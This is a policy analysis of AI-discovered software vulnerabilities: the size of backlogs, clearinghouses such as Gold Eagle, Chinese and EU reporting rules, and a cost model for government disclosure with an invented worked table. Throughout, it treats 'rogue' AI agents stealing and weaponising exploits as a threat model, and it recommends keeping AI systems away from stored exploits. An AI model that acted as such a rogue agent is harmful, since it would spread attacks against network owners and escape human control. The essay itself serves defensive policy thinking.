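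Anthropic did not say how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners had patched. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot measure this, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own products. The patched share is probably much higher than for open-source software, where repairs often depend on volunteers. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. But if the partners had patched 90% of the flaws, about 12,900 would remain.

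More is public about the open-source flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of them, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the dashboard's figures for May.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
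| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. These rates are rough because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November count and probably misses some patches that maintainers don't announce.

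In May, Anthropic could reasonably attribute the lack of patches to most of its reports being recent, but that explanation was weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. A bigger problem is that too few people are available to fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

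Not all of the 4,458 are real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The curl project found that most of those it received did not describe vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has a second queue, of flaws it has not yet reported. The security firms it pays had confirmed 6,009 findings by 2 November but had sent only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were repeats or already known, so the queue is shorter than that. Still, Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. These would be the most valuable to a thief, because maintainers cannot work on a patch for a flaw they don't know about.

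Critics have used lower figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen traces the difference to a status label in Anthropic's records, which marks 217 findings as fixed although maintainers have released patches for 629. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also took a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. An earlier VulnCheck post has better evidence that waiting is dangerous. It reports that 18 of the flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them, so someone else had probably noticed at least some of those 18.

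In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic expects the public to trust its figures while it withholds the details. The complaint is fair for the partners' 129,000 flaws, because there is no public record to check. But publishing the details of unpatched flaws would give attackers information they would otherwise have to steal.

Most of these flaws are probably of little use in an attack. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. However, defenders have had a chance to fix public flaws, so the figure is a poor guide to what a thief could do with unreported ones.

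A backlog like this would help a strong rogue agent less than its size suggests, because an AI model found every flaw in it and a similar model could find many of them again. A weaker agent would gain more, since it might never find them alone. State stockpiles may include flaws that AI has missed, so a single state exploit could be more useful to a strong agent than hundreds of flaws from a backlog. But each additional place where an agent could steal unpatched flaws reduces how much the state's stockpile adds to the danger.

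### Gold Eagle

The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could collect many such flaws in one place. The White House set it up under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI innovation and security. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can report flaws found with AI. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws are most urgent. According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it then notifies the software's makers through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA also uses for ordinary disclosures.

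Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate repairs rather than order them. At the launch in July, the administration had not said which of Gold Eagle's three managers (the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War) would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data. CISA and the Treasury launched the reporting tool in August (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

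The NSA's role is unclear. The Wiley alert does not mention it, but the NSA is part of the Department of War. A company that reports a flaw in someone else's product to Gold Eagle could therefore be informing the NSA's parent department before the product's maker knows. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used these reports to build exploits. A published rule barring its offensive teams from seeing the reports would give companies a better reason to take part.

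Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, although the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. The danger of theft had come up earlier in connection with Glasswing, when Justin Beals, founder of the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use such powerful models become high-value targets.

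His argument applies even more strongly to a clearinghouse, because it collects flaws from many companies, while a software company in Glasswing holds mainly flaws in its own products. In early 2024 hackers broke into two of CISA's own systems through flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. Few companies can write a patch that quickly, so the ministry usually learns of a flaw before it is patched. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

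The ministry has enforced the rule. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software used across the internet, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry.

Chinese intelligence probably benefits from the rule. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares reports with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service behind many Chinese hacking groups. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and that the increase likely reflected the rule's first full year in force.

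The study shows that the spies have a way to get the reports, but Microsoft's inference rests mainly on timing. Chinese groups could also have used more zero-days because they had more money or better researchers. No public evidence traces a particular flaw from a company's report to a Chinese attack. The closest case predates the rule. In November 2018 a researcher won a Chinese hacking contest with an iPhone exploit, and MIT Technology Review later reported that Chinese hackers had used it to spy on Uyghurs before Apple patched the flaw in January 2019.

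Even if Chinese spies never opened the ministry's database, it would still be a tempting target for other countries' spies. It includes flaws in foreign products as well as Chinese ones, so a leak would endanger people who have never dealt with the Chinese government.

### The EU's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. A maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks.

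The European Commission proposed the 24-hour deadline in 2022. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government bodies would gain access to an up-to-date list of unpatched flaws, which hackers would want to steal and governments might use for spying. The experts asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and wanted makers to report a flaw only after they had a way to deal with it.

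Legislators kept the deadline but added safeguards. The first warning contains little technical information. A second report, due within 72 hours, describes the flaw in general terms, and the maker must send a full account no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team can delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons, and in exceptional cases even ENISA receives only an outline at first. Flaws that researchers exploit in good faith do not count as actively exploited. The law does not include the ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted.

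A thief would get less from the European collection than from the Chinese one because it holds fewer flaws, someone is already exploiting them, and the most useful details should arrive after the fix. But even a brief warning reveals which product has an exploitable flaw, and that hint is more useful now that an AI model can search for the flaw. The strongest reason to accept this risk is that the attacks have already begun, so defenders in other countries may need the warning at once.

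### Weaknesses in encryption

AI companies also know of weaknesses that aren't specific to one product. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. This stayed secret for months. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

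The companies have not broken the encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

Privately telling the maker, the usual remedy for an undisclosed flaw, does not work here because no single maker can fix the problem. Everyone who relies on the affected encryption has to switch to a newer kind, which could take years. The NSA has publicly urged organisations to start switching.

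The discovery also weakens one of the better arguments for secrecy. Michael Hayden's example of a NOBUS weakness took acres of supercomputers to exploit. If two companies can find such weaknesses independently, a rival state with similar models and enough hardware may be able to find them too. A rogue agent on stolen machines would probably lack the computing power.

### Reducing what a thief can take

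The simplest way to limit the damage from a theft is to keep fewer unpatched flaws. If flaws arrive at a steady rate, the average size of a backlog is

$$L=\lambda W,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of flaws that arrive each day and $W$ is the average number of days they wait. At 21 flaws a day, an average wait of 200 days leads to a backlog of 4,200, while a wait of 30 days leads to one of 630.

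Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadlines on 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details publicly after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, down from 90. Anthropic will share details sooner if a patch comes out, but will generally wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical account. Makers who are close to a fix can ask for 14 more days.

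Shorter deadlines could backfire if maintainers can't keep up, because attackers would learn about unpatched flaws. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace with each project before sending it many reports. This reduces the load on maintainers but keeps flaws in Anthropic's queue longer, before the deadline starts.

Another precaution is to record less about each flaw. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer about a flaw, its public ledger shows only a date and a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the report. The hash lets anyone check later that Anthropic had the report on that date, without revealing the flaw. But the full reports still have to exist somewhere, because maintainers need them.

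Keeping flaws in separate places limits the size of a single theft but doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose a clearinghouse holds 10,000 flaws and has a 5% chance each year of losing them all to a thief. If ten organisations each held 1,000 flaws and had the same 5% risk, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 40%, but each theft would take only 1,000 flaws. The expected loss is 500 flaws a year in both cases. If only one of the 10,000 were good enough for a fast worm, the chance of losing it would also be 5% in both cases. Separation helps only if the organisations don't share copies, and once a company reports a flaw to Gold Eagle, at least two organisations hold it.

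Fast repair is the best protection, because even a complete copy of the records loses its value once the flaws are fixed. When the attacker got into Mozilla's bug tracker, 43 of the 53 severe flaws already had a fix. Mozilla fixed seven of the other ten, including the one used against Firefox users, within 36 days of the attacker learning about them.

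## Whether governments should disclose more vulnerabilities

A software maker cannot repair a flaw that only a government knows about. American and British policy already officially favours telling the maker, so most of the argument is about how many exceptions to allow and how long they should last.

### Who wants what

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil liberties group whose lawsuit made the VEP's text public, wants the exceptions to end. Speaking for the group, Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee in June that the government should "fully commit" to disclosing flaws and helping to fix them. He argued that as AI makes searching easier, more people will find the same flaws, so secrecy will become less valuable and prompt fixes more valuable. His examples are EternalBlue and the NSA exploit that APT31 copied. In both cases the attackers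 apparently got hold of the NSA's own tools rather than rediscovering the flaws, so the examples are good evidence that stockpiles leak, which is a separate reason for disclosure.

Microsoft took a similar position two days after the WannaCry outbreak began. Its president, Brad Smith, called for a rule requiring governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. He wanted the rule in an international treaty, which he called a Digital Geneva Convention. Microsoft would gain from such a rule, because the NSA's researchers would in effect be testing its products for free, but its customers would gain too.

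Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, want to move beyond the VEP. They argue that AI will help people find so many flaws that the United States must change how it chooses which ones to keep. They don't object to government hacking itself, which they say most states do to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries.

A high volume of cases is a problem for a process in which several agencies examine each one. Officials reviewed about 100 flaws in one year around 2015. If AI raised that number to 1,000 a year, the agencies would receive about four new cases every working day, with five working days to respond to each.

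Other critics put more weight on repair. In an article abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair.

Officials who defend keeping some flaws secret usually accept that there is a conflict. In 2017 the White House acknowledged that maintaining cyber capabilities "creates a tension" with other duties, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that disclosing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament.

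### Lost intelligence

In his White House statement of April 2014, Daniel himself argued for keeping some flaws secret. He wrote that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack, prevent the theft of trade secrets, or even reveal more dangerous flaws that other hackers are using. The intelligence the NSA gathered with EternalBlue suggests that the loss can be large.

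An agency that discloses a flaw loses the intelligence it would have gathered by exploiting it. AI reduces this loss if it shortens the life of secret flaws. An exploit that brings in intelligence worth \$10 million a year is worth about \$74 million over its lifetime if the yearly chance of losing it is 13.5%, but only \$20 million if the chance is 50%. The agency also loses only the intelligence it cannot get another way, so if AI can find a replacement exploit within a month, the loss is about a month's worth of intelligence.

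An agency can still gather intelligence through a flaw after disclosing it, because many organisations take months to patch and the flaw works against them until they do.

These replies are much weaker for a flaw that AI cannot easily find, which may stay secret for years and would be hard to replace. But such a flaw would also help a strong rogue agent most if it leaked, because the agent would be unlikely to find it alone.

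### Rivals who keep theirs

Joyce's point about disarmament is that rival states will keep looking for flaws even if the United States discloses the ones it finds, and AI will probably help them. Most assessments suggest that China already has models with cyber abilities like those of the leading American ones, or will have them in slightly less than a year, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

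Patching a software flaw also disables a rival's exploit for the same flaw, whereas a country that scraps its missiles leaves its rival's missiles working. If China has also found the flaw, disclosure takes it away from both China and the United States and protects American networks. If China has not, the United States loses a source of intelligence and gains protection only against later discovery or a leak.

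Keeping a flaw in a phone secret may help an agency watch a rival's hackers and learn what they are planning, which is a legitimate reason to do so. But that reason depends on what the flaw gives access to, which has little to do with the size of the rival's stockpile. Keeping the flaw secret also does nothing to stop the rival from using a different flaw in a power station.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

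A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI has made this problem much worse. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as its patch appears. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this assumption a reasonable but imperfect model of how attackers behave. Healey writes that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months five years ago to about three hours now.

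Project Zero responded to this by disclosing sooner, although it looks like an argument for secrecy. It used to give makers up to 90 days to write a patch and users up to 30 more to install it. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. It will cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich reasons that attackers are increasingly likely to find the flaw during the wait, so the wait protects users less than it did.

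Anthropic is shortening its own deadlines for the same reason. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising as models improve.

These deadlines start when the maker learns of the flaw, so the delay gives the maker time to write a patch. When a government keeps a flaw secret, the maker isn't working on a patch, and the delay protects users only if nobody else finds or steals the flaw.

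### Overloaded maintainers

Software makers already have more flaws than they can fix, as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows. In April 2026, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. A Microsoft manager told colleagues that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

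Government disclosures would add very little to this load. In NetCaucus' *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, said that one company had needed about 50 urgent patches a year two years earlier and needed 40 a day with Mythos. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, about as many as that company had to patch in a day.

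A more serious worry is that government reports would delay other repairs. Software makers told Project Zero that a strict deadline would lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones reported by others. They also warned that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. A flaw that an intelligence agency found worth using probably deserves priority, but the maker can't know this unless the agency gives some indication of how dangerous the flaw is.

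More money for repairs would also help. Schwartz said that writing fixes with AI seems to cost more than finding flaws with it, and Liz Chernow of the cable company Comcast pointed out that engineers have to check that each patch doesn't break something else. CSIS wants Congress to pay for repairs in open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. The government already runs Gold Eagle to help set priorities.

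### Machines that never get a patch

Some machines will stay vulnerable whatever the government discloses. Guariglia concedes that some critical systems may be unpatchable. Anthropic makes exceptions to its disclosure deadlines for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical standard. For such systems, disclosure may tell attackers about a flaw that the owners can't fix.

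Owners who know that a system is vulnerable can still act to protect it. When the SQL Slammer worm struck in January 2003, Healey's employer, an investment bank, disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched its systems. A hospital could disconnect a vulnerable machine, restrict access to it or replace it early. Guariglia wants the government to keep accurate inventories of its systems and retire those that nobody maintains.

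A government can also act on machines it doesn't own. After Chinese hackers used a flaw to break into tens of thousands of organisations in 2021, the US Justice Department obtained a court order that let officials enter victims' computers and remove the hackers' software. Healey calls the order unprecedented. Many owners would find this alarming, and removing the software does not fix the flaw that let the hackers in.

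If a flaw cannot be patched and users cannot take precautions against it, secrecy may be the best protection. An agency could then stop using the flaw and privately warn the owners of affected systems, as the VEP charter already allows for government bodies and allies.

### A decision rule

A simple rule can show how these considerations combine for a single flaw over one year. Let

- $V$ be the value of keeping the flaw,
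- $r$ the chance that an attacker finds it independently,
- $l$ the chance that the government's exploit leaks,
- $h$ the harm that people would do in either case,
- $a$ the chance that a rogue agent uses the exploit after a leak,
- $H$ the total harm that this agent would do, and
- $s$ the share of $H$ that is due to the leaked exploit (the counterfactual share).

The government should keep the flaw only if

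$$V > (r+l)h + l \cdot a \cdot s \cdot H.$$

The first term on the right is the expected harm from people, and the second is the extra harm from a rogue agent. The numbers in the table are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. The value of keeping the flaw is 10, the chance of a leak is 2%, and people would do 100 of harm. Where a rogue agent is possible, it has a 5% chance of using a leaked exploit and would do 10,000 of harm.

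| Case | Rediscovery | Counterfactual share | Harm from people | Harm from agent | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rogue agent | 5% | – | 7 | 0 | 7 | Keep |
| Agent gains a lot from the leak | 5% | 50% | 7 | 5 | 12 | Disclose |
| Agent gains little from the leak | 5% | 10% | 7 | 1 | 8 | Keep |
| No rogue agent, faster rediscovery | 15% | – | 17 | 0 | 17 | Disclose |

With these numbers, the possibility of a rogue agent reverses the decision when the leak accounts for half of the agent's damage, but not when it accounts for a tenth. The decision changes when the leak's share of the damage reaches 30%. Faster rediscovery has a larger effect than the rogue agent in either case. If the chance of rediscovery were above 8%, the government should disclose this flaw even if rogue agents were impossible.

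Real values for the rule's inputs are hard to find. The 2% chance of a leak is compatible with the public record. Known losses have happened about 0.38 times a year, and if each exposed 5% of a stockpile, which is a guess, the yearly chance for any one flaw would be 1.9%. The published rediscovery rates don't quite fit the rule either, because they leave out attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret.

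The chance that a rogue agent uses the exploit is the least certain number. In the second row, lowering it from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the agent's part of the cost from 5 to 0.5, and the government should keep the flaw. Raising it to 50% would increase that part to 50, far more than everything else combined. A sensible official could believe either figure, so the rule is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

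### What the rule leaves out

Above all, the rule omits the harm that remains after disclosure. It treats disclosure as if every owner installed the patch immediately.

The invented office gateway from the account of the VEP has 200,000 devices in use, of which 40,000 would never get the patch. If the government discloses the flaw, those 40,000 stay at risk. If it keeps the flaw secret, all 200,000 are at risk, but only if an attacker finds the flaw or steals the exploit. Secrecy therefore puts fewer gateways at risk on average if the chance of such a discovery or theft is below 20%. This assumes that attackers would certainly exploit a disclosed flaw, and it ignores the time that the other owners take to patch.

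At a combined 7% a year, as in the first row of the table, that takes about three years. If the owners planned to replace the gateways within two years, secrecy might protect more of them than disclosure would. Over ten years, the chance of rediscovery or a leak would be about 52%, so secrecy would expose about 103,000 gateways on average, compared with 40,000 after disclosure. Machines that never get a patch are therefore a good reason for secrecy only when they will soon be out of use.

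The rule also considers one flaw at a time, although exploits tend to leak together. Suppose a stockpile contains three exploits that would each serve a rogue agent equally well. If all three leaked, any one would add almost nothing to the harm, because the agent could use the other two. A board that reviewed the flaws separately could reasonably keep each one and miss the danger of keeping all three, so reviewers would have to consider such exploits as a group.

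A rogue agent might also find the government's flaw itself. The accelerant claim excludes this harm because the agent took nothing from the stockpile. But the harm matters when choosing between keeping and disclosing a flaw, because an earlier patch would have closed it. The substitution objection is therefore less reassuring about disclosure policy than about leaks. Disclosure would still remove some of the flaws that a strong agent might find, though the effect would be small if the agent had many others to choose from.

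Finally, the rule uses averages. A government might accept an expected loss of \$5 million a year from routine break-ins but refuse a one in 2,000 chance of a \$10 billion disaster, even though the averages are equal. An official who thinks this way should give the rogue-agent term more weight than the formula does, but should also worry about a worm released by people, which could be just as destructive.

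### Ways to change the policy

The charter lets a majority of the board decide whether an agency's interest in a flaw is "overriding". A stronger default toward disclosure could require near unanimity to keep a flaw, or give the agencies responsible for defence a veto. It could also require the expected benefit of keeping a flaw to be, say, twice the expected harm, because the agency that wants to keep it is usually the one that estimates its value. Under that test, the government would disclose the flaw in the first row of the table to the software's maker, because the benefit of 10 is less than twice the harm of 7. Congress could write the default into law, which would make it harder for an administration to weaken it unnoticed. With a stronger default, the government would lose some intelligence, including from flaws that would never have leaked.

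The board currently reviews each kept flaw every year but can renew its decision indefinitely. A firm time limit would shrink the stockpile. With a one-year limit, an agency that adds seven flaws a year could never hold more than seven, compared with about 52 at the RAND rate of loss. But an agency may need months to reach its target, and a deadline gives it a reason to use the exploit before time runs out. Extensions could deal with the first problem if a more senior official had to approve them, but the limit would have little effect if every flaw got one.

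Officials could apply a stricter rule to the few flaws that could drive worms, defined as those that meet Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit. They might disclose all of these flaws, or keep one only for a short time with the president's approval. The rule would affect only a small part of the intelligence programme, but the loss would still matter, because an exploit that works on millions of machines without any action by the victim is as attractive to a spy as to someone writing a worm.

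Silvanovich argues against basing disclosure deadlines on severity, because attackers are no less likely to find a severe flaw than a minor one. This is a sensible objection to giving makers extra time for minor flaws, but not to disclosing the worst flaws first, since the harm depends on how likely discovery is and how much damage would follow. A harder problem is that an attacker can sometimes combine two lesser flaws into something much worse. Rapid7, a security company that also wants the VEP updated, proposes that vulnerability records note this risk. Reviewers would need to check each new flaw against the rest of the stockpile.

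The government could exempt fewer flaws from the VEP. It could refuse to buy a flaw unless the seller allowed it to go through the process. Sellers would probably charge more, and some would sell elsewhere. But bought flaws seem to be among the least likely to stay secret, so paying extra for the right to disclose them could be worthwhile. The exemption for sensitive operations is harder to remove, because some operations would be at risk if ten departments knew about them. A small group of cleared reviewers from defensive agencies could examine these cases.

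**Prepared patches.** An agency that keeps a flaw could write a draft patch, or instructions for limiting the damage, and store it until a leak or a decision to disclose. The maker would still have to test the fix but could start from the agency's draft. Anthropic already includes a patch or other protective measure with its reports where possible, and Google is working on a tool that writes and applies fixes. Agencies often lack the source code of commercial products, so their patches might be rough. This also depends on noticing the leak, which apparently took the CIA at least half a year and Trenchant more than two years.

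Governments could make leaks less likely by keeping fewer copies of each exploit, giving fewer people and no AI systems access, and requiring two people to approve every transfer. If these measures halved the chance of a leak in the second row of the table, from 2% to 1%, the total cost would fall from 12 to 8.5, and the government could keep the flaw secret. Better storage can therefore sometimes replace disclosure, but it doesn't prevent others from discovering the same flaw or rivals from copying an exploit when an agency uses it.

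AI gives agencies a reason to check how securely they store exploits. According to CSIS, Mythos was reportedly able to break into the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If so, secrecy labels and network rules may protect a stockpile less well than officials have assumed. Barring AI systems from the stored exploits would also remove one way for a model to steal or leak them. A complete ban would be difficult for an agency that uses AI to find flaws, because the model that finds a flaw necessarily has the details. The agency could instead run that model on an isolated machine, delete its working records after each search and keep all other models away from the results.

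### Mutual reduction between states

Joyce's objection to unilateral disarmament would be much weaker if rival states disclosed flaws together. They could start with flaws that more than one of them knows about, but no state wants to show its list to the others. In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) propose a way to find the flaws that appear on more than one list without revealing the rest.

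Each state would describe each of its flaws in a standard form listing the affected product, the type of weakness and its location in the program. The states' computers would then compare the descriptions using *multi-party computation*, a branch of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing that data to one another. For example, two friends could use it to learn whether they had picked the same restaurant, and if they hadn't, neither would learn the other's choice.

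If two states entered the same flaw, the system would report a match. It would not disclose the flaw to anyone, and each state would decide what to do. Reinhold and colleagues assume that a state would then be more willing to tell the software's maker, because a flaw that a rival also holds is less reliable as a weapon and more dangerous to the state's own networks. A patch would protect those networks and make the rival's exploit useless.

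The designers expected little trust between the participants. Any state could check for matches at any time without asking the others, no central authority would hold the lists, and nobody could change or withdraw an entry. The system is meant to remain secure for each state even if all the others cheat. The designers had in mind a group of about five states, the size of some earlier arms control agreements, but wanted the system to handle more.

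A system that compares the flaws states enter and tells them of any matches has several weaknesses. It would miss a match if two states described the same flaw differently, and report a false one if they described different flaws in the same way. No state can verify that the others have entered everything, and each would be tempted to leave out its most valuable flaws. A state might also enter flaws it merely suspected, to find out whether a rival had them. After a match, both states would know that their exploits might soon stop working, which could encourage them to use them at once.

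A system that disclosed only the flaws two states had both found would remove those that matter less to the danger from a rogue agent. A flaw that two states have found independently is probably easier to find than one known to a single state, so a capable agent has a better chance of finding it without a leak. The unusual flaws would stay in the stockpiles, and the counterfactual share is likely to be highest for those. If two states each held 50 flaws and had five in common, disclosing those five would still leave 45 in each stockpile.

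The proposal could help more against ordinary attacks. It could remove flaws that several states could already use, without any of them losing much. No state is known to have adopted it.

### Which reforms depend on rogue agents

The rogue-agent risk changes the decision only for a limited range of flaws. In the second row of the table, it adds 5 to the cost of keeping a flaw worth 10, which matters only if people would do between about \$71 million and \$143 million of harm with the flaw. Above that range, the government should disclose the flaw even without a rogue agent, and below it, the government should keep the flaw even with one.

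Perhaps few real flaws fall in that range. The example assumes that a leaked exploit would let an agent do an extra \$5 billion of damage. An exploit that powerful would probably also let a hostile state do far more than \$143 million of damage, as two states did in 2017. The main exception would be an exploit that people find hard to turn into a worm but an AI agent could use easily.

| Reform | Case without rogue agents | What the rogue-agent risk adds |
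|---|---|---|
| Stronger default | Strong if AI is speeding up rediscovery | A modest amount, mostly for borderline flaws |
| Time limits | Strong for the same reason | Fewer old, unpatched flaws for an agent to use after a leak |
| Stricter rule for worm-capable flaws | Strong, on the evidence of 2017 | More than for most reforms, since a spreading agent would want these flaws most |
| Fewer exemptions | Strong, because sellers may have other customers | Very little |
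| Prepared patches | Moderate | Some, because agents can attack within hours |
| Tighter storage | Strong, given the known thefts | Some, because a public leak is an agent's easiest route |
| No AI access to stored exploits | Moderate, because models can also spill secrets by accident | Most of the case |
| Mutual reduction | Moderate, if states would take part | Little, because the unusual flaws would remain |

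Keeping AI systems away from stored exploits is the only reform on this list justified mainly by the risk from AI systems themselves. It is easier to adopt before agencies start relying on AI to manage their exploits.
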